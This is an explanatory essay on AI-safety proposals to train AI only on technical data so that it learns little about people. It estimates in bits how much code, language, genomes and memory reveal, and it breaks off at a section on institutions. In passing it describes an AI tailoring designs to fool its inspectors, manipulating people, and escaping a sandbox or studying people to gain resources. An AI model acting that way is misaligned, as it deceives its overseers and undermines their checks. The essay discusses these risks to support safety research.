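# How much can be inferred about humanity from code, physics and engineering data

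## The question and the quantities it turns on

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, much of which is about people, including what they want, what they fall for and how they talk to each other. A few researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, have suggested training an advanced system on mathematics, code and science instead, in the hope that a system that knows little about people can do little to deceive them. But people also wrote this technical material and left traces of themselves in it. Whether the plan can work therefore depends partly on how much there is to know about humanity and how much of it the technical material reveals. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, measures both amounts in the same unit, the bit.

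### An AI that does not model people

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, made the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main worry was about checking an AI system's work. A system might design a transit network for a new city, which people inspect before anyone builds it. If the system knows nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. But a system with a detailed model of its inspectors may have made the design look good by fitting it to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also feared bugs, because a faulty system with a good model of human psychology is close to one that manipulates people.

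They acknowledged that it is not obvious how to put such a system to good use, and that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people reveal "at least a little information" about the human motives behind them. For instance, someone solving a puzzle learns something about whoever designed it. They did not say how little information this is, though the amount matters a good deal.

The name "STEM AI" comes from Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In his version, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to make sure its reasoning stays within that sandbox. He reasoned that a model without a rich picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick anyone. He doubted that the sandbox was enough, since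 a model inside it could build other models that do reason about the outside world. He also pointed out that a system with no understanding of people could not help align later systems with human wishes.

A related proposal restricts what the AI thinks about instead of the data it receives. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is very good with material objects and technology but that its designers have kept from modelling minds, apart from an approved class of simple models. A commenter on the entry objects that hardly anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety, and that an AI that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people probably has something deeply wrong with it already. Counting bits helps only with the narrower question of whether withholding the data would keep the system ignorant of people, and doesn't answer either objection.

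Developers already filter training data, on a much smaller scale. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper covered in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), trained versions of an open-source model on data with stand-ins for dangerous material removed, such as information related to bioweapons. The resulting models were worse at producing harmful information and about as good at most other things, and the protection was harder to tamper with than safeguards added after training. These results are encouraging for filtering in general, but bioweapons are a narrow subject that most documents have nothing to do with, whereas people had some part in producing every file in a technical corpus.

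### Bits and how to count them

An inferrer is whatever draws the conclusions, whether an ideal reasoner, a trained model or a person. A *bit* is the amount of information that settles one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An inferrer that has no idea which side of the road a country drives on needs one bit to find out. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so ten bits would single out one among 1,024.

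The inferrer's *prior* is the set of probabilities that it gives to the possibilities before it sees the data. In this case that means one half for left and one half for right. *Entropy* is the average number of bits that the inferrer still lacks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

The even prior has an entropy of 1 bit. An inferrer already 90% sure of "right" has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because the answer will usually just confirm what it expected.

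*Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing one thing lowers the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Suppose the inferrer receives an engineering drawing of a car from the country in question, and that nine cars in ten (an invented figure) have the steering wheel on the side away from the kerb. The drawing moves the inferrer from even odds about which side of the road the country drives on to nine to one in favour of one side. The inferrer's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the drawing carries 0.53 bits about this question, even though the file may be several megabytes. The inferrer gets this information only if it already knows how the steering wheel's position relates to the kerb.

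These quantities need a list of possibilities with probabilities attached. Some objects, such as the grammar of English, arose once and come with no such list. Their information content can instead be measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has a very small K, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program does much better than listing the tosses. Choosing a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No algorithm can compute K for every object, but the size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

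### Facts that no filter can withhold

Only contingent facts about humanity are worth counting here. A *contingent fact* is one that could have been otherwise under the same laws of physics, such as the English word for water. The boiling point of water at a given pressure is not contingent in this sense, and neither is any theorem.

Many facts fall between the two. They concern people, but an able reasoner might guess them without meeting any. Bridge builders, for example, need some way to pass on plans, and agents that deal with each other repeatedly gain from keeping track of who cheats. This limits what the proposal can deliver, because the general theory of bluffing and bargaining is game theory, a branch of the mathematics inside the sandbox. A filter can keep an AI from learning which lies people tend to believe, but it can do little to stop the AI from working out what a lie is.

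The boundary is a matter of degree, and bits express the degree. If the inferrer gives a fact the probability p from physics and general reasoning alone, then learning it takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose that an inferrer is 90% sure that any species with engineers can see light. The news that humans can see is then worth 0.15 bits. The word "water" is another matter. In British English it has four sounds, from an inventory of around forty, so an inferrer that knows the inventory and the length of the word but nothing else needs about 4 × 5.3, or 21 bits. (Somewhat fewer, in fact, since some sounds follow each other more often than others.)

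### The chain from people to inferrer

Information about people reaches the inferrer in stages. People live as they do, and some of them write code, take measurements and draw up standards, which is where most of what is true of humanity drops out. Then somebody filters the result, perhaps by deleting comments, names and dates. The inferrer reads what is left and draws its conclusions. Write P for the facts about people, C for the corpus as its authors wrote it, F for the filtered version and Z for the conclusions. If each stage depends on P only through the stage before it, then

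$$I(P;Z) \le I(P;F) \le I(P;C)$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. No later step can add information about humanity that an earlier step removed. The proof is short. The information that C and F together carry about P splits up in two ways:

$$I(P;C) + I(P;F \mid C) = I(P;F) + I(P;C \mid F)$$

Since F comes from C alone, F adds no information about P once C is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore I(P;C) is at least as large as I(P;F), and the same argument applies to the step from F to Z.

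For an AI, this means that intelligence can't substitute for data. Benthall (2017) reached a similar result with a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent, finding limits to how far the agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. Benthall concluded that concern about AI would be better directed at policy on who can access and store data. That seems right about the limit on what can be inferred, but it doesn't establish how far present systems are from that limit. A reader who can't break a diary's cipher learns nothing from it, even though the encrypted text contains all of the diary's information and a more skilled reader could recover it without any new data. A later model could therefore infer more from a corpus that looks harmless with today's models, up to the limit set by the inequality.

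The condition about stages also matters because real projects easily break it. A filter can add information if its designer uses knowledge from outside the corpus. For example, if the designer deletes every log entry that falls on a public holiday, an attentive inferrer could work out the holiday dates from the gaps.

Training is a larger source of information about humans. Garrabrant discussed the subject again with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, largely in terms of mutual information with humans, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Shah thought that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, but he came to accept that feedback matters too. If trainers score only results, such as whether the physics is right, the scores can be fairly independent of human nature, but if they also score how the system reached its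 results, their judgements carry information about the trainers themselves. Shah guessed that this would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and increase it by perhaps 1% in a sales or marketing system, though he said he had made up the ten.

He added that a system could also learn about people after training. A very capable system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them quickly. Shah thought that he and Garrabrant would both call the approach unlikely to work. Garrabrant gave a small but not negligible chance that systems which do not model humans could be enough to "save the world", and thought this justified the research.

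Each of these routes lets information from people reach the inferrer without passing through the filtered files. A strictly technical corpus, which contains only code, measurements, designs and standards, excludes them all. An estimate for such a corpus therefore applies to the most careful version of the proposal.

### What a megabyte can hold

A one-megabyte file is 8 million bits long, so it can hold at most 8 million bits of information about anything. Source code is repetitive, so suppose a compression program shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, or 2 million bits. Most of those bits concern the job the code does and the machine it runs on. If one in a hundred depends on contingent facts about people, the file carries 20,000 bits about humanity. The 8 million is a firm limit, but the quarter and the hundredth are placeholders, and the hundredth in particular could be wrong by a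 large factor in either direction.

A file's size, whether raw or compressed, doesn't measure how much the file reveals about people. A megabyte of the digits of π compresses to a short program and reveals little about people except that they count in tens and how they encode digits. A megabyte of thermal noise from a sensor hardly compresses at all, so it contains close to 8 million bits, but practically none of them are about people. The bits about people also don't simply add up across files, because a thousand programs that all show people counting in tens provide the same fact, which should be counted only once.

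### Why the starting point matters

The number of *bits needed* to learn a fact is equally ambiguous, because it depends on what the inferrer already knows. People speak about 7,000 languages. An inferrer that has a full description of each and considers them equally likely can identify the right one with log₂ 7,000 = 12.8 bits, or 13 yes-or-no questions. An inferrer with no descriptions has to learn the language's sounds, words and grammar, which takes millions of bits (a published estimate for one adult's knowledge of English is about 12.5 million). Both are correct answers to "how many bits does it take to know which language these people speak?", though they differ by a factor of nearly a million.

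In the first case, the millions of bits are still needed, but they are in the catalogue. At a million bits per language, with no saving for what languages have in common, 7,000 descriptions take up 7 billion bits, or most of a gigabyte. The inferrer must have got these descriptions from somewhere.

Unequal priors also change the number of bits needed to identify a language. If the inferrer weights languages by their number of speakers, identifying one that one person in eight speaks takes 3 bits, while identifying one with 800 speakers in a world of 8 billion takes about 23.

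Disputes about how much an AI could infer from scraps of data often come down to how many hypotheses it is assumed to start with. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's alien-message story, a civilisation learns a great deal about unseen beings from very little data, but it has a huge number of hypotheses and the means to search them, whereas a blank neural network trained on compiler code has almost none. This matters when developers take a model already trained on web text and continue its training on filtered technical files, because the model already contains the catalogue of hypotheses and may need only 13 bits to pick one out.

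The comparison therefore has to begin with how many bits it takes to specify human languages, minds and institutions from a stated starting point. That count determines the least data that could settle a given question, which can then be compared with the measured information in code and engineering files. How much of this information an inferrer could extract depends on its prior, so the choice of prior comes next, followed by tests on trained models, which are far from ideal reasoners. The last quantity is the smallest number of bits about people that would be enough to influence them.

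## Counting the bits in a language

Language is a good place to start counting because linguists already divide it into sounds, words, meanings and grammar. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates an adult's knowledge of English at 12.5 million bits. It follows the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of an atomic bomb test from how far the blast carried scraps of paper and came within a factor of two. Only the order of magnitude of such an estimate is likely to be reliable.

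### From sounds to grammar

At each level, Mollica and Piantadosi took the learner's entropy before hearing the language and subtracted the entropy afterward, much as in the formula for mutual information. The learner starts out treating every possibility as equally likely. The calculation uses only the possible outcomes of learning, so the result doesn't depend on how children learn.

The difference between "p" and "b" lies largely in the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. Mollica and Piantadosi let this delay range over 400 milliseconds (it can be negative), which gives a starting entropy of log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. An adult expects delays to follow a bell curve around a typical value. If the curve has a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds, its entropy is ½ log₂(2πe × 12²), or 5.6 bits. The adult has therefore gained 3 bits, which is their figure for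 sounds like "p". They allowed three such cues of 5 bits each for a consonant and 15 bits for a vowel. Fifty sounds at 15 bits each make 750 bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, a compromise between counts that differ mainly in what they treat as one word. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a similar figure, 42,000 dictionary headwords for a 20-year-old American. To estimate the information in the sound of each word, Mollica and Piantadosi calculated its *surprisal*, −log₂ of the probability that a simple statistical model gives it. The average word takes 43 bits under a model based only on how common each sound is, and 16 bits under one that also uses the three preceding sounds. They guessed that the true figure was lower and chose 10 bits a word, or 400,000 bits in all.

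Ten bits a word is too low for an average surprisal. The probabilities of 40,000 different words can't add up to more than one, so their average surprisal is at least log₂ 40,000, or 15.3 bits. But an unordered list of which sound sequences are words, without their meanings, could take 10 bits a word if the 40,000 words were picked from about 15 million pronounceable sequences.

Meanings make up most of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space with many dimensions. Someone who learns the word "accordion" can rule out nearly all of the space, even if they aren't sure whether a concertina counts. Using distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, they estimated that learning a word provides 0.5 to 2 bits of information per dimension. With 300 dimensions at 1 bit each, 40,000 meanings take 12 million bits.

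People also know roughly how common words are. When 251 online participants were asked to pick the more common of two words, they were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi inferred that people distinguish about four levels of frequency, which is 2 bits per word. They counted every pair from the same level as an error, though a guess would be right half the time. Allowing for guesses gives about two levels, or 1 bit per word, which is also their lower bound.

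Syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, takes surprisingly little. "Bill met John" and "Jill's sister cried" both have three words, but "met" groups with "John" in one and "Jill's" with "sister" in the other. Knowing which grouping is right takes 1 bit. A sentence of *l* words has this many possible groupings, if each step joins two parts:

$$C_{l-1} = \frac{1}{l}\binom{2l-2}{l-1}$$

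An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible binary parse trees, so choosing the right one takes about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that cover a wide range of English constructions and got 697.

The following table gives their estimates in bits.

| Level | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
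| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess averages about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) estimates that an English-learning child hears about 10 million words a year. At that rate, the learner retains about 0.07 bits per word heard.

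### Matching words to concepts

The lower bound for meanings comes from a separate argument, and it is the most useful number in the table for judging what technical material could reveal. Suppose that the learner already has 40,000 concepts and a list of 40,000 words, but has no idea which word goes with which concept. The first word could belong to any of the 40,000 concepts, the second to any of the remaining 39,999, and so on. The number of possible matchings is 40,000 × 39,999 × ... × 1, written 40,000!, and picking out the right one takes

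$$\log_2(40{,}000!) \approx 553{,}809 \text{ bits}$$

or about 14 bits a word. If someone points at a dog and says "dog", that first lesson is worth 15.3 bits. Later lessons are worth slightly less as the pool shrinks, and the last word comes free.

This calculation isolates the arbitrary part of a vocabulary, to the extent that sound is independent of meaning. Even an inferrer given every concept would lack half a million bits.

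The figure assumes that every word must be matched separately. But someone who knows "teach" can guess "teacher", and a typical college student knows only 12,000 to 17,000 families of such related words. Matching one word from each family takes roughly 145,000 to 214,000 bits. Matching the thousand most common words takes only about 8,500 bits.

### Objections to the estimate

The computer scientist Denny Vrandečić enjoyed the paper but rejected its assumptions about meaning. In *How much information is in a language?*, he granted that a child might have concepts such as "mother", "red" or "hot" before learning the words. But he argued that people need language to construct many other meanings, so a learner has no existing concept to link the new word to.

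That is a good objection to using 553,809 bits as the total for a child. The missing concepts need their own entry in the count, although the matching itself still takes the same number of bits. If half the concepts were missing and each took 300 bits, they would add 6 million bits.

Vrandečić also asked where the 300 dimensions come from and what they mean. Mollica and Piantadosi counted the bits needed to place each word along the dimensions, but not the bits needed to define the dimensions themselves. This may not matter much, because a learner has to learn each dimension only once. If defining one took 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of uncompressed text, all 300 would add 3 million bits and raise the total to 15.5 million. His doubt that such a space can hold every meaning is harder to quantify. If he is right, the 12 million figure has little basis.

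The number of dimensions matters more. Published estimates run from 100 to 500, which at 1 bit each would put the total between 4.5 and 20.5 million bits. The formula for meanings also seems to contain an error. Mollica and Piantadosi made the entropy of a bell curve in many dimensions depend on log σ, where σ is the standard deviation, but their own formula for one dimension uses log σ². Correcting this doubles the bits for meanings, which raises the best estimate of the total to 24.5 million bits and the upper estimate to 80.8 million. But they also treated the dimensions as independent. Real features of meaning overlap (anything that barks is also alive), which lowers the total by an unknown amount.

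The treatment of syntax looks like the weakest part of the estimate, but it hardly affects the total. Counting only a choice among groupings leaves out much of grammar, such as which words are verbs and which verbs allow which constructions. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) describes another method, called minimum description length. Under this method, a linguist adds the bits needed to write a grammar's rules to the bits needed to encode a body of language using those rules, and prefers the grammar with the smallest sum. This would count the rules that the groupings leave out. Just labelling each of 40,000 words with one of eight parts of speech could take up to 120,000 bits, which is 170 times the whole estimate for syntax but only 1% of the total.

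Mollica and Piantadosi studied only English. Mollica told ZME Science that the numbers were broad enough that they might carry over to other languages. That is plausible, since a language with twice as many sounds would need only 750 more bits. Vocabulary size could make a difference, because halving or doubling the 40,000 words would change the total to about 6 or 25 million bits.

Finally, the paper lists several kinds of knowledge that its estimate leaves out, including intonation, speakers' accents, which words tend to occur together, and *pragmatics*, the knowledge of how people use and understand words in context. Including them would raise the total by an unknown amount. The omission of pragmatics is unfortunate here because persuading people requires it.

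### What a second language adds

In The Week's *Kids absorb 12.5 million bits of information to master a language* (2019), Piantadosi thought it unlikely that bilingual people store word meanings twice, because languages share many of them. Someone who learns French after English, for example, already knows what water is. Word frequencies probably carry over too, since most people talk about water more often than about accordions.

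Most of the remaining information is the 400,000 bits for the new word forms and the 553,809 bits for matching them to concepts. Sounds and syntax add about 1,400 bits, for a total of roughly 955,000 bits, or 120 kilobytes. An inferrer that already has human concepts therefore needs about a million bits to learn English, while one that must also learn the concepts needs 12 million or more.

Some meanings differ between languages. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If a tenth of the 40,000 meanings were new and took 300 bits each, they would add 1.2 million bits, bringing the total for the second language to about 2.2 million. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* quotes an older figure of about 4 million for a foreign language, which is reasonably close but weak support because it is second-hand.

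At 12.5 million bits each, a catalogue of all 7,000 languages would take up 87 billion bits, but storing the meanings only once for all languages reduces this to about 6.7 billion. Similarities between related languages would reduce it further, because the German "Wasser" is easier to guess for someone who knows the English "water".

### Language models as an upper bound

Nobody seems to have made a new estimate for a whole language since 2019, but language models provide a crude check. A model that writes fluent English must contain the information needed to write it, along with whatever else it has learned, so the model's total information is a rough upper limit for the written language. That total is hard to measure, because the size of the model's file is a poor guide to it.

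One reason is that much of the file is wasted space. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-type models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. The models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the file size but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

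At 3.6 bits per parameter, 12.5 million bits would fit into about 3.5 million parameters. Morris and colleagues tested a model with 3.7 million parameters that memorised 13 million bits. So a tiny model can hold as much information as Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for an adult's English, though this doesn't show that training could put that knowledge into it. The capacity per parameter also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of models. At that capacity, the same information would need about 16 million parameters.

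At 3.6 bits per parameter, a larger model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, some 2,300 times the estimate for English. Much of that capacity stores facts about the world. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from the number of facts stored in it, and cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

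Capacity also overstates what a model has learned if training never filled it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore measured the training run instead of the file. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits a text piece by piece, and both train their models on each piece as it arrives. A piece costs few bits if the current model predicts it well and many if it doesn't. The early pieces are expensive, and what they cost beyond the finished model's rate estimates how much the model has learned:

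$$|P| \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

Here Z_i is the i-th piece, P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished model. If the number of bits needed per byte fell in a straight line from 8 to 2 over a million bytes, the model would have absorbed about 3 million bits. Finzi and colleagues caution that this calculation isn't rigorous, and it typically gave results several times larger than their stricter method.

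*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial data, which then read Wikipedia text in one of six languages, including English, Chinese and Arabic. After a million bytes, its prediction loss had fallen from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. By the same formula, it gained at most about 7 million bits from the text, and probably far fewer, because the loss usually falls fastest at the start. But a million bytes of English is only about 170,000 words of running text, which is too little to include most of the words an adult knows, and predicting a word well doesn't require knowing what it refers to.

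Finzi and colleagues found that the amount of structure a model can extract typically grows with the amount of data, so no single number of this kind can describe a whole language. A larger library contains rarer words and idioms, but also more about its writers and their world, and the formula counts all of this together.

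## Counting the bits in innate psychology, memory and institutions

Children learn a language from other people, but some of human psychology doesn't have to be taught. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from learning. He gives the example of deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own species. Such tendencies have to pass from parent to child in the DNA, so the size of the genome limits how much innate psychology there can be.

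### The genome as a ceiling

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so each letter takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, give the same figure and point out that it rests on the implausible assumption that every letter matters to the brain.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give a rounded figure of about 10⁹ bits for the human genome. They credit the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 10⁸ base pairs, with 2 × 10⁸ bits, and the same rule of two bits per base pair gives 6 × 10⁹ for a human. The sixfold difference doesn't affect their argument, which concerns a gap of five or six powers of ten.

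The figure of 6 billion bits leaves out physics and a description of the cell that reads the DNA, both of which the inferrer must already have. The genetic code, which assigns an amino acid or a stop signal to each of 64 three-letter words, takes at most 64 × log₂ 21, or about 281, bits to specify. The information in the rest of the egg is harder to count, though the mother's genome encodes most of the egg's proteins. Given all this and some description of the womb and the outside world, an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could in principle simulate the growth of a brain. The genome's size is therefore a ceiling on the Kolmogorov complexity of inherited psychology.

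The real amount is probably much smaller. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) found that repeats make up 53 to 58% of ape chromosomes other than X and Y. Compressing these repeats would save less than that percentage, because old copies have picked up different mutations. Much of the remaining DNA has no known effect. If we guess that a tenth of the genome affects the body and that half of that tenth affects the brain, innate psychology would take at most 300 million bits.

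### Wiring rules instead of a wiring list

The brain has far more connections than the genome could list. Zador put the human brain at 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections take

$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues reached a similar figure, at least 10¹⁵ bits, for the cortex alone. The mouse genome is also too small to list its brain's connections. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022) estimate in *Constructive connectomics* that a plain table of them would fill at least 10 terabytes, while the mouse's DNA holds less than a gigabyte. The list would fit in the genome of *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection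 between them takes about 90,000 bits.

A mammal's genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain. A rule can be very short. For example, connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours produces a grid of any size. Kerstjens and colleagues proposed a more realistic rule. When a cell divides, its daughters have roughly the same pattern of active genes as the parent and usually stay close together. Related cells therefore end up in the same region with similar patterns, which could work like nested postal addresses. A growing nerve fibre could reach a distant target by following the patterns of its own cell's ancestors, one after another, and then those of another branch of the family tree. In simulations based on gene activity in mouse brains, fibres following this rule reached specific distant targets and formed a plausible wiring pattern. A compact rule could therefore specify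 much of a brain's wiring, though real brains may not use this one.

But rules can't account for all the detail. A program of 6 billion bits can't by itself produce an object whose Kolmogorov complexity is 10¹⁵ bits. If an adult's wiring is that irregular, nearly all of the irregularity must come from chance and experience. Nachev and colleagues argue that brains start out partly random and adjust through feedback, so different people end up with different wiring for the same job. They cite a circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's gut, which can produce the same rhythm from different settings, in different animals or in one animal at different times.

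The accidents of one person's wiring aren't facts about humanity, and an inferrer could understand people very well without knowing those accidents. What all humans share has to come from the genome, from experiences everybody has, or from both. The 10¹⁵ bits describe a single brain, so the genome's 6 billion bits are the better upper bound for innate human nature.

### Generating a large network from a small one

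It isn't obvious that general wiring rules can hold specific knowledge, such as what a snake looks like. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether they can, using artificial neural networks. They call the mismatch between genome and brain the *genomic bottleneck*.

In their experiments, a large network performs a task and a much smaller one represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the large network. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and then used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point. For handwritten digits, they ran this cycle 500 times.

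The digit network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. Small networks with 1,973 parameters in total, 322 times fewer, generated a version that recognised 94% of unfamiliar digits before any further training. With 613 parameters, accuracy was 79%. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated strengths, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The small networks had therefore encoded where the strong connections belong as well as how common they are.

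Results varied on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes, a 92-fold reduction gave 76% accuracy before training, against 89% for the fully trained network. A network that played the video game BeamRider lost almost no performance at about 3,500-fold compression. The main result for a simulated running cheetah used only a 4.9-fold reduction.

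Shuvaev and colleagues had also hoped that the bottleneck would keep the most general knowledge, which would help with new tasks. But starting from the compressed digit network made learning pictures of clothing slightly slower than starting from scratch. They suspected that both sets of images were too simple to require general knowledge of what things look like. Starting from the compressed photograph network did help with photographs of house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. This was as good as starting from the uncompressed network.

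These experiments show that a short description can hold knowledge of a specific task, but they don't measure how many bits a human instinct takes. The compression ratios count parameters, and 1,973 parameters at 32 bits each come to about 63,000 bits for recognising ten digits. They also leave out the large network's overall design, which the researchers supplied. None of the tasks involved dealing with other individuals, which is the part of psychology that matters most for manipulation.

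A human genome that specified all the brain's wiring would also have to compress it about 600,000-fold, far more than in any of the experiments. Large networks may be easier to compress, however. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the labels need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so 37 binary digits are enough to label every neuron in a human brain. A bigger difference from biology is that their method feeds what the large network has learned straight back into the "genome". They acknowledge that evolution doesn't work this way but expect the net effect to be similar.

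### From chimpanzee to human

An inferrer that already understood chimpanzees would need only the differences. Biologists have long put the single-letter differences between the two genomes at about 1.2%, or 36 million letters. Listing them means recording where each difference is and which of the other three letters appears there. For a genome of *n* = 3 × 10⁹ letters and a proportion *d* = 0.012, this takes

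$$n\,[H(d) + d \log_2 3] \approx 3.4 \times 10^8 \text{ bits}$$

where H(d) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *d*. Each difference costs about 9.4 bits.

That count covers only the DNA that lines up letter for letter. Using complete ape genomes, Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5 to 27.3% of an ape genome either fails to align with other species or doesn't match them one to one. Gaps affected 5 to 15 times as many letters as single-letter changes did, though partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. These ranges cover several ape species, but if the lowest value, 12.5%, held for humans and chimpanzees, 375 million letters would have no simple counterpart. At two bits each, they would add 750 million bits and bring the raw total to about 1.1 billion, more than three times the earlier figure.

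But spelling out every letter uses more bits than necessary. On human chromosome 2, most of the sequence that doesn't align with other primates is repetitive, according to *Incomplete lineage sorting of segmental duplications defines the human chromosome 2 fusion site*. An exact copy of an existing stretch can be described with three numbers (where it came from, how long it is and where it went), which take less than 100 bits however long the stretch is. A reversed stretch can be described by its two endpoints, which take 63 bits. Yoo and colleagues catalogued 1,140 reversals longer than 10,000 letters between ape species, whose endpoints would take about 72,000 bits in total. An efficient list of the differences between humans and chimpanzees therefore probably takes between 300 million and 1.1 billion bits.

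Most of these differences have no effect on behaviour. Some don't separate the species, because people also differ from one another at the same place. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* describes an alignment of eight human and twelve other ape sequences that helps distinguish differences between species from differences among people. But a difference that takes few bits to describe can matter a great deal. Yoo and colleagues list human-specific genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, which both arose as copies of older genes.

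If 1% of the raw count affects behaviour, the difference between human and chimpanzee nature takes 3 to 11 million bits to specify, about as much as a language. The 1% is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An inferrer with only a technical corpus would also need the bits for everything the two species share, such as fear and infants' attachment to their mothers, because it wouldn't start with any knowledge of chimpanzees.

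### What an adult remembers

People also retain information from experience, about 10⁹ bits by adulthood according to an estimate by Landauer (1986) in *How Much Do People Remember?*. He measured what people could remember instead of guessing from the number of synapses. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes this approach as treating memory like a telephone line from the past to the future and measuring how much gets through.

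Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music, and took a test minutes to days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. In many experiments, a group that hadn't been exposed to the material took the same test, to show how many answers people could get right by guessing. To illustrate how scores turn into bits, suppose the unexposed group gets half of the true-or-false questions right and the exposed group gets 80%. The uncertainty about each answer falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so memory supplies 0.28 bits per question.

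Dividing the amount remembered by the study time gave about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would gain 42 million bits a year, or 2.9 billion in 70 years. Landauer also made estimates that allowed for forgetting, and others based on how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory. The results clustered around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

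Merkle thought the figure was probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude, which seems fair. The lifetime calculation assumes that people retain as much from ordinary experience as from deliberate study, though much of daily life is repetition. People can also take in information faster than 2 bits per second. The 2018 record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards was 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 226 bits, so the rate was 18 bits per second, but the record holder had to remember the order for only about five minutes.

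*Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticized the estimate in *Cognitive Science*, the journal that had published it. Landauer replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A billion bits is the amount of past experience that people can put to use. The brain's storage capacity could be far larger, and Landauer speculated that a large surplus is what lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. The estimate also leaves out the mental processes that operate on memories, and skills such as riding a bicycle.

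Most of the billion bits aren't facts about humanity either. They include the layout of a childhood home and a good deal about how physical objects behave. If a tenth of them (another guess) were common knowledge about people in the same society, that would still be 100 million bits, or eight times the estimate for English.

### Putting bounds on customs and institutions

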